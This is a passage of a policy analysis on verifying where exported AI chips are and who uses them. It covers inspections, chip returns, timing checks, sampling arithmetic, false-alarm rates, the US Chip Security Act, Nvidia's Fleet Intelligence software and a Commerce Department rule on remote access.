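For an on-site inspection, the company supplies a rack map, a list of serial numbers and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The names matter because one defendant in the Super Micro case allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors check everyone's credentials and test that the machines work. Inspectors could quickly screen the machines by serial number, then confirm the result by getting a signed attestation from a chip that is switched on. Even without a list of serial numbers, a visit can show that the company's building is too small to hold the thousands of chips it has bought, which means some must be elsewhere.

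Fixed cameras avoid repeated travel. In Avellar and Grunewald's design, each camera holds a key that identifies its footage and is in view of at least one other camera, so anyone interfering with it would be filmed. Like a GPU's key, the camera's key identifies the device but not the room it is in. The design therefore adds location data to the footage, but the best commercial camera Avellar and Grunewald found had no documented way of recording it. They also suggest using laser scanners, as some nuclear inspectors do, to detect movement around the racks. A forger would then have to fool two kinds of sensor at once.

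In a guided walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and the auditor decides where it goes. The auditor may ask the employee to open a certain rack or hold up a newly made-up code. These unpredictable requests rule out an old recording and make it harder to generate a fake video in real time. They don't rule out a live video from the wrong building, unless the auditor knows the right building well enough to notice.

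### Asking for a chip back

In a short-notice return, the chip travels to the inspector instead. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the holder 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chips and send them back. Avellar and Grunewald would require a well-known courier, such as FedEx or DHL, to make it harder to ship a chip from the wrong country unnoticed. They suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, to limit spending on secure rooms and training.

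An airliner covers the 2,600 km from Shenzhen to Johor in about four hours, so a smuggler could carry one GPU back in hand luggage, give it to a courier and still meet the deadline. Doing this for 20 GPUs at once would be much harder, because someone would have to pull them out of working servers and get them through customs without attracting attention. Asking the same holder for several chips at once therefore gives better evidence than asking for one.

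Avellar and Grunewald argue that returns would be a small burden because data centres already replace faulty GPUs. This holds if BIS samples a whole country's chips, but not if it tests each data centre separately. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would need 450 replacements a year, and recalling 149 GPUs a year would increase that number by a third. But a centre with 1,056 GPUs would replace only about five a year, so recalling 149 would be about 30 times its normal number of replacements. Each return would also break the server's seal, as a repair does.

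CSET's researchers are less impressed by returns. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only timing and on-site inspection met all four criteria. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, says in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that inspection by mail and by video both failed on security. The flight from Shenzhen supports CSET's view of returns. Avellar and Grunewald's "high" rating for timing also looks generous for today's chips, most of which can't run the timed exchange themselves. They define "high" as difficult to evade even for well-resourced state-linked groups, but such a group could set up a relay.

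### What the checks would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that checking location by timing would cost under $1 million for firmware development, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. The annual range would pay for 100 to 500 landmarks at $25,000 each. They attribute these figures to IAPS, but IAPS's own summary gives a lower total of less than $1 million to set up a software scheme and maintain it for several years. The number of landmarks probably explains much of the difference. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) gives CSET's range as 39 to 500 landmarks, and 39 at $25,000 each would cost just under $1 million a year.

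Even $12.5 million a year is only $125 per GPU when spread over 100,000 GPUs, while a GPU in a $400,000 server is worth about $50,000. Most of the cost is also fixed. A landmark in Singapore can time ten thousand GPUs for almost the same cost as eight, whereas the number of visits needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of data centres.

CSET compared on-site inspection with timing checks by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Inspection didn't find more than timing in any scenario, Feldgoise told Tavenner. That consistency is impressive because the researchers didn't know the true costs or the true amount of smuggling and had to try many combinations. But the simulation can't show how often a real smuggler would fool the timing check. CSET also recommends inspections for following up leads, which timing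 checks can't do.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objects that these budgets leave out a security risk. It argues that using a GPU's protected environment for location checks would give attackers a new route into the chip and defeat the purpose of the protection. New firmware can contain new flaws, but GPUs already sign attestation reports in answer to outside requests, and a short timed exchange would extend this function. Avellar and Grunewald would also limit how much of the chip the new code could reach. More practically, R Street notes, citing CSET, that some controlled chips have no protected environment, so the verifier would have to check those another way.

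### How many chips to check

Inspectors can't visit every GPU, but they can learn a lot from a random sample. Let d be the share of GPUs that are not where the register places them. One GPU chosen at random is in its place with probability 1 − d. If the inspectors choose n GPUs independently, the probability that all of them are in place is (1 − d)ⁿ, so the probability of finding at least one missing is

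P = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

If a fraction d of the GPUs is missing, the probability that n random checks find none of the missing ones is (1 − d)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this probability can be at most 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − d). If 2% of the GPUs are missing, n must be at least 148.3, so the inspectors need 149 checks.

| Share missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
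|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The same 149 checks are enough for 10,000 GPUs or a million. A small fleet needs slightly fewer because the inspectors never check the same GPU twice. For a data centre with 1,000 GPUs, they need about 138 checks. For a single server with one of its eight GPUs missing, they have to check all eight.

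If all 149 sampled GPUs are in place, up to 2% of the fleet could still be missing, which in a fleet of 100,000 means 2,000 GPUs worth about $100 million. If one is missing, the share missing from the whole fleet could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 3.7%, at 95% confidence. The inspectors would need a larger sample to tell an isolated theft from a smuggling business.

The formula also assumes that each check is a separate random draw. Smugglers usually move whole servers, so after one GPU in a server has been checked, checking the other seven adds almost no information. Checking all 152 GPUs in 19 randomly chosen eight-GPU servers would save travel, but if 2% of the servers are missing, the sample has only a 32% chance of including one. Drawing each GPU at random could mean visiting over a hundred sites to check one GPU at each, which is another reason to do most of the checking remotely.

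### When a clean sample is misleading

The calculation assumes that a missing GPU always fails the check. With a week's notice, however, a holder can bring diverted servers back or borrow similar ones. If the holder can put every missing GPU back before the inspectors arrive, they will find nothing missing, whether they check 149 GPUs or 10,000. The bill before Congress lists "periodic" on-site audits among its options, but Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that visits have to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections.

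Substitutes can also increase the number of checks needed. Suppose 2% of GPUs are missing and the holder has replacements that pass half the time. The detectable share falls to 1%, and inspectors need 299 checks instead of 149. If the replacements always pass, no number of checks is enough. Spending on a better check, such as a signature from a GPU that the inspector has cut off from outside networks, may then be more worthwhile than spending on a larger sample.

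Sampling fails if the holder chooses the sample, because the holder will choose GPUs that are there. An inspector who walks through the building and picks racks at random makes almost the same mistake, since every GPU in those racks is present and a missing one can never come up. To detect missing GPUs, the inspector has to draw numbers from the register before the visit and then ask to see those GPUs. Picking from the racks can reveal GPUs that shouldn't be in the building, so a thorough inspection would do both.

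### More false alarms than real ones

The difficulty with timing checks is false alarms rather than sampling, because timing can cover every GPU that is switched on. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 GPUs have gone to China, and that the timing check flags 90% of those but also 2% of the rest, because of slow connections and similar faults. These rates are assumptions, since nobody has published rates for a real fleet.

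| | GPUs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Where they should be | 99,000 | 1,980 | 97,020 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,880 | 97,120 |

Only 900 of the 2,880 alarms, or 31%, are real. The check is fairly accurate, but 99 of every 100 GPUs have not been diverted, so even a small error rate among those produces more false alarms than real ones. If only 0.1% of GPUs were diverted, about 4% of the alarms would be real. The true share of GPUs that are diverted is unknown. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but Feldgoise cautions that such estimates are very uncertain.

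An alarm should therefore lead to another check rather than an accusation. If a second check had the same error rates as the first, and its errors were independent, it would flag 810 of the 900 diverted GPUs and only about 40 of the 1,980 honest ones. About 95% of the GPUs flagged by both checks would be diverted, but one check or the other would have missed 190 of the original 1,000 diverted GPUs.

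Timing the same GPU again wouldn't work as well. Some honest GPUs fail because of brief congestion, and a few more days of measurements will clear them. Others are in a data centre whose provider always sends traffic by a long route, and they will fail every time. If this second group accounts for half of the false alarms, 990 honest GPUs will remain under suspicion however many times they are timed.

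The verifier could first repeat the measurement over several days, if possible from a closer landmark, since that costs almost nothing. For GPUs that still fail, the second check should depend on something other than the network, such as a guided video walkthrough at a few hours' notice. If the holder refuses or the walkthrough leaves doubts, an inspector should visit the site unannounced. Far fewer than 2,880 investigations would be needed, because one bad router can set off alarms for every GPU in a building, and one phone call may explain them all.

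More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If every honest GPU had a 2% chance of a false alarm each day, each would set off about seven a year, and the verifier would soon stop paying attention. This is another reason to wait for a consistent pattern before raising an alarm.

### Chips that don't answer

A smuggler doesn't need a relay or a copied key if nothing happens when a GPU never replies. The servers in the Super Micro case allegedly travelled in boxes, so landmarks would have received no replies from them on the way.

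Many GPUs with honest owners also fail to reply. They may be on a ship, in a warehouse, on a shelf as spares, or in a server switched off for repair. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. That is six times as many as Nvidia's tool covers.

Before installation, the verifier has to rely mainly on paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips through the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the warehouse's receiving log, and checking that the quantities and destinations match the licence. They rate this method's effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents. A seal on the crate and an occasional visit to the warehouse would strengthen the evidence.

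After installation, the main decision is how long a GPU may go without replying before the verifier raises an alarm. Suppose that 3% of the 99,000 honest GPUs are off on any given day, but only 0.1% stay off for a month. An alarm after one day would flag 2,970 honest GPUs. An alarm after 30 days would flag 99, and if all 1,000 diverted GPUs were silent, more than 90% of the alarms would be real. However, a smuggler would have a month before the alarm. The verifier could shorten that time by asking for an explanation after a few days and sending inspectors only after longer silences.

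A rule on missing replies would have to specify at least the following:

- **The first reply.** The rule should set a deadline for it, counted from the date of export, and state what evidence the holder must provide until then.
- **Silence after installation.** It needs a time limit for the holder to explain, and a longer one after which an inspector goes to look.
- **Planned absences.** A holder who wants to store or repair GPUs should give notice, with a limit on how many can be away at once. Otherwise a smuggler could list a whole shipment as spares.
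- **Broken GPUs.** At 0.45% a year, a fleet of 100,000 produces about 450 dead GPUs, worth some $22 million when they worked. A holder could report a smuggled GPU as broken, so the rule should require the dead one back. It may no longer be able to sign anything, and staff would have to identify it by a tag.
- **The verifier's own failures.** R Street warns that attackers could flood the landmarks with traffic and put them out of action. If unrelated data centres all go silent in the same hour, the fault is probably in the landmarks, and the lost time shouldn't count against the holders.
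- **Consequences.** Silence is not proof of diversion, but it has to lead to something a smuggler wants to avoid, such as an unannounced visit or a halt to further sales.

### GPUs missing from the register

All of these checks start from a list of known GPUs. Nuclear inspectors learned the limits of that approach in Iraq. The IAEA's early safeguards relied heavily on routine inspections of individual facilities, and Avellar and Grunewald say this reliance contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. An inspection can confirm that everything a country has declared is in order and still miss activity at an undeclared site.

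The agency then moved to what it calls the state-level approach. It considers a wide range of information about a country's nuclear capabilities and adapts its inspections to that country, no longer checking only whether each facility's accounts balance.

For chips, the equivalent of an undeclared facility is a data centre full of GPUs that nobody registered, or that the register lists as scrapped. A random sample from the register can't reveal it. According to Tavenner, BIS already uses other sources that might reveal it, including trade data, intelligence, tips from industry and companies' own disclosures. Two of the cases in the news in 2026 began this way. Bloomberg found the Shanghai rack through serial numbers in Chinese documents, and Lava found the B300s by looking at China Telecom's network.

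The same information can improve the sampling. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 GPUs are missing, and 800 of those are among the 10,000 that small resellers sold. In that group 8% are missing, so 36 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a missing GPU, compared with 299 checks across the whole fleet. If inspectors checked only small resellers' customers, smugglers would notice and start buying through larger resellers, so inspectors should still check some of the other customers at random.

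## What the proposed US law and Nvidia's programme require

In 2026 no US statute required the makers or owners of exported AI chips to take part in location checks, but by early December Congress was close to passing one, the Chip Security Act. Nvidia had begun to require some foreign customers to use location software, and the Commerce Department had issued a rule on who may use exported chips from abroad.

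### How the Chip Security Act changed

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Under the bill's text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, the Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every controlled AI chip before anyone exports it or transfers it within a foreign country (*Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025).

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up version from that July, loosened the requirement by extending the deadline to one year and listing several mechanisms that would satisfy it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later substitute by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June the bill's Republican sponsor, Bill Huizenga (2026), proposed adding another version to the annual defence bill in *Amendment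 to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 substitute | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What a chip needs | Location verification | A mechanism that can show illegal diversion to a "destination of concern" | The same, so far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
| Accepted methods | Any feasible form of location verification | A choice that includes periodic audits and pings | Audits, company statements, pings, or others that Commerce approves |
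| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | Commerce must require a report when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Commerce may require such a report |
| Stronger mechanisms | Study within one year, then Commerce must require any it finds appropriate within two more | Study within two years, then Commerce may require them within two more | The same |

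The later versions are also easier to satisfy. Under the 2025 bill, a licence holder who learned that the Johor server had moved to Jakarta would have had to report it, because Jakarta is not the address on the licence. The later versions require only a mechanism that shows whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern, which in the June text means a country under a US arms embargo or any other that Commerce names. If the server replied to a landmark in Singapore within 10 ms, that would show it was not in China, but would not reveal the move to Jakarta.

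The March version did, however, improve on the original's reporting requirement. Suppose the Johor server's replies slow from 3 ms to 30 ms and stay slow. Nobody has credible information that it has moved, so the 2025 bill would not require a report. Under the March version, the check has failed to confirm that the server is outside China, and this must be reported to BIS once the owner has had a reasonable time to fix the fault. The same would apply to a server that stopped replying. The June amendment changed "includes" to "may include", which left Commerce to decide whether to require these reports.

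The 2025 bill would also have required Commerce to study ways to verify workloads and to change how an illicitly acquired chip functions. The June text mentions neither, but it lets Commerce examine any other method it thinks appropriate.

### What would count as a mechanism

The June text accepts four kinds of mechanism, and Rehman points out that one is enough. The Commerce Department chooses which one, and may choose differently for different regions and companies.

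The first is on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination. The second is a periodic "attestation" from a company that all its chips are accounted for. Here the word means a statement by people, not remote attestation by a device, and the July 2025 draft used the clearer term "certification". Commerce could accept the statement from a company headquartered in the United States, a subsidiary of such a company, or another company that Commerce considers reliable. The US company or its subsidiary must also show that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

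This option suits a large American cloud company that runs its own buildings abroad. It would be a poor choice for a server maker that sells its products and loses control of them, as Super Micro did with the servers that went to Company-1. The person who signs the statement could sincerely believe it and still be wrong if somebody moved a chip without telling them.

The third option is "ping-based location verification" through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware. The definition doesn't mention a signature or specify which component must answer the ping. Commerce could write a rule that lets the host server's network card answer, in which case a decoy could pass, or it could require an answer that depends on a secret inside the GPU. The Act's general requirement of "reliable verification" supports the stricter reading, but Commerce would decide. The fourth option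 allows any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that demonstrates with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

The June text of the Act does not direct Commerce to mandate a location mechanism that requires physical changes to hardware. That leaves out FlexHEG's guarantee processor and enclosure, and a timed exchange would have to run on the existing chip with new firmware. If the firmware could not keep the secret bits from the server's owner, the Act would not direct Commerce to require a chip that could.

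The proposed law would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and to require designers, sellers, distributors and others to supply this information. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory. An auditor checking a fleet would need it to choose GPUs before a visit.

### The bill in December 2026

The Senate's version of the defence bill contained the Chip Security Act in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the final package. Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard that his was the last approval the negotiators needed. People familiar with the talks told her that they expected the text within days and that the Act and two related bills had undergone "minimal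 changes".

The final text had not appeared when Eastland wrote, and both chambers still had to pass the package, as Congress has done every year for half a century. She described the Act as requiring either location tracking or "inventory monitoring", so it apparently still allowed a choice of methods. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Under the June text, however, an untagged chip could comply if it were kept in a warehouse that an auditor visits once a year.

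If the president signed the bill in December 2026 and the June deadlines remained, exported chips would need a first mechanism by December 2027. If Commerce decided to require stronger mechanisms and used all the time available, they might not become compulsory until December 2030.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia acted before Congress by offering Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centres. The operator installs an agent, a program that sends readings of the GPUs' use, temperature, power consumption and faults from its servers to a dashboard in Nvidia's cloud. The location technology behind the service estimates which country a chip is in from reply times, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

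The service was voluntary at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling, because an operator could decline to install it. By early November 2026, Nvidia required cloud companies in South-East Asia to join if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the software.

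A company that buys GPUs for its own work is not a neocloud. Company-1 in the Super Micro case allegedly ordered its servers as if for its own use, so the new requirement might not have applied to it.

The identity check is weaker for the older GPUs that are covered. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence works with three generations of chip, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but includes cryptographic attestation only for the last two. The H100 and H200 are Hopper chips. Nvidia's list of attestation claims has an entry for Hopper, so the limitation is probably in Fleet Intelligence and not in the chips. Until Nvidia adds attestation for Hopper to Fleet Intelligence, an official using it to check an H200 would have the agent's readings but no signature from the GPU.

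According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia has not explained how it will verify location during government audits, so it is unclear whether a GPU's signature covers the timed message. If the signature doesn't cover it, a cheap computer in Johor could run the agent, answer Nvidia's servers promptly and pass the attestation requests on to the GPU in Shenzhen.

The agent is a second weak point. Its code is open source, so customers can inspect it, but a dishonest customer can also change it. The GPU's signed report covers only the GPU's driver and built-in firmware, so it would still pass if the agent had been altered. This matters most if the agent, rather than Nvidia's servers, measures the delay, because an altered agent could report any delay its owner chose.

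An owner can also remove the agent and keep using the GPU, since Jacobs notes that the software cannot disable it. Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties or enforcement procedures, according to Udinmwen. Nvidia could refuse to sell the customer more chips, which would be a serious threat to a cloud company planning to expand, but not to a shell company that already has its one shipment.

Nvidia's planned inspections would have the same conflict of interest as any exporter's checks on its own customers. Earlier in the autumn, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended its dealings with Megaspeed by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs there. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Nvidia's count may still have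 been correct, since counting GPUs doesn't show who is using them.

### The Commerce rule on remote users

The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as the United States tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of advanced AI chips. Companies in China could not lawfully buy the chips, but they could apparently get around the ban by renting time on them in neighbouring countries. Even a perfect location check would have passed every GPU rented this way, because none of them was in China.

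The interim rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 therefore regulates the customer. Its threshold of 12 million units of processing performance equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It would take 94 servers like the one in Johor to reach that threshold. The rule restricts companies that are based in, or owned by a parent based in, Macau or one of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

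Companies must do most of the checking. According to National Law Review, an exporter must obtain and keep records of how the foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether a restricted company indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve that before shipping. The exporter must also warn the buyer that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS's permission. An operator that was already serving restricted customers above the threshold when the rule took effect on 19 November has until 17 February 2027, 90 days later, to obtain a licence.

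These checks are only as reliable as the ownership records they use. A Chinese company could rent through an intermediary, and although the rule forbids this, an exporter may not discover it. The company could also rent 700 GPUs in each of several data centres. The rule counts data centres together if they share workloads, but BIS would have to show that they do, and a GPU's location and identity would not show this.

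The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the programs that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A data centre's legal position can therefore depend on what its GPUs are running. An operator could falsely declare that 1,000 GPUs were running a recommender system when they were training a language model. To check, BIS would need something like a signed log of jobs, which the published accounts of the rule do not mention.

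Malaysia may supply part of the missing evidence. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. A site that had imported 800 GPUs but drew only enough power for 80 would warrant an inspection, although power readings would not identify the customer.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now says its rules have prohibited such rentals since October 2023, when it banned exports "for an entity" based in China, according to *BIS Buys a New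 Toaster*, but a court might disagree. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the two bills accompanying the Chip Security Act, has provisions against remote access and could settle the question.

### What each measure could establish in Johor

The three initiatives overlap less than the publicity suggests. The table shows what each would let an official learn about the Johor server, assuming the final Act resembles the June text.

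| Measure | Identity | Condition | Location | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit under the Act | Good, if the auditor picks GPUs from a register and has them sign | What the seals and tests show that day | Good for that day | Nothing |
| Company statement under the Act | The company's word | The company's word, if the statement covers it | The company's word | Nothing |
| Pings under the Act | Good only if the GPU signs the timed exchange | Nothing without attestation | Outside China, while the server is on and answering | Nothing |
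| Fleet Intelligence | Signed for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, unsigned for Hopper | Signed for the same two generations | An estimate of the country, open to relays unless the signature covers the timing | How busy the GPUs are, from unsigned readings |
| Commerce rule | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing beyond the licence papers | The customer's ownership, from company records |

The last column has the fewest entries, even though the Commerce rule depends on how the chips are used. An audit, a keyed timing check and the data centre's customer records could together give the official reasonable evidence that the right GPUs were outside China and that a known company was paying for them. The official would still have to take on trust what the GPUs were computing.

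### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, used those words about the bill's tracking mandates in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, later gave a different account to MIT Technology Review. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives responded to technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

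Foster wants the bill to pass, and only he has described those conversations. Nvidia's actions are better evidence. Eighteen days after the interview appeared, the company announced that it would require customers on several continents to run software that can locate GPUs, which suggests it thinks the task is feasible.

It is fairer to complain that the technology is untested. Nobody has published a trial in which a capable opponent tried to fool Fleet Intelligence or any other timing system for AI chips. This complaint has less force against the Act, which allows Commerce to start with audits and requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. But read literally, that wording would postpone a better timing method that became ready six months after enactment to the second, optional stage.

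### Back doors and privacy

The Chinese government has treated location checks as a security threat. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20 chip, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia replied that its GPUs have no remote off-switch or built-in tracker, and repeated this when it introduced the monitoring software.

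The June text applies to any controlled chip exported to a foreign country, including chips sold to China under licence. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese customers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. If such sales went ahead under the Act, the Chinese buyers' chips might have to respond to an American company's servers.

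The bill's clause on kill switches does not ban them. Under the clause, nothing in the Act shall be construed to "direct" the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside a permitted area). The Act therefore does not order kill switches, but it does not forbid Commerce to seek them under other powers, and the next lines preserve all of Commerce's other enforcement authority. The protection for cybersecurity also became narrower. The July 2025 draft referred to mechanisms that "undermine" cybersecurity, and the June text refers to those that "meaningfully undermine" it.

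Software that reports on GPUs can do harm even without a kill switch. Each additional program has to be secured, and Lava found the B300s through a monitoring program that was exposed. A timing check can be much smaller than Fleet Intelligence because it needs only a random challenge, a reply and a signature, while the Nvidia agent also collects readings of memory use and of the traffic between GPUs. These readings help operators find faults, but they could also give Nvidia, or someone who broke into its cloud, some idea of what a customer was doing.

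It would therefore be better for privacy to separate the two functions and send the location check to a verifier that receives nothing else. The June text supports this only vaguely. It would require Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when developing the stronger second-stage mechanisms, and to propose ways of applying the first rules in countries that restrict the movement of data. It doesn't limit what the first mechanisms may collect. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used the software, but a government requirement could change that.

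### Lost sales

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) expects BIS to need ten more staff, at a total cost to the government of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The estimate omits what Nvidia and its customers would spend on landmarks, firmware and audits. Exporters have no right to a licence, so the office does not count new licence conditions as a mandate on companies. The office also expects BIS to deny more licences.

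The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* predicts compliance costs for Nvidia as well. The restriction on remote customers is the larger commercial threat, since Nvidia warned in July that the proposal to regulate them could have "a material impact on our business". The restriction is meant to stop some of that business, so losing that part is no argument against the rule. Losing honest customers who buy Chinese chips to avoid being monitored would be a real cost, but nobody has published a good estimate of how many would do so.

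Two provisions in the June text address this group's concerns. The first requires Commerce to recommend whether chips with security mechanisms should have easier access to more countries, so an honest buyer might gain from accepting a check. The second lets Commerce waive the Act's requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and if its existing powers have failed to deal with competition from unmonitored foreign chips. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification, which makes it difficult to waive the requirements quietly.

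### Periodic visits

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, wanted random visits instead of "periodic" ones. But "periodic" visits could still be a surprise, and Commerce could define the term in its regulations as visits at random times with no more than a day's notice. Under the June text, Commerce would have 270 days after enactment to propose those regulations and invite comments, so anyone who wants surprise visits would have until about autumn 2027 to ask for them.
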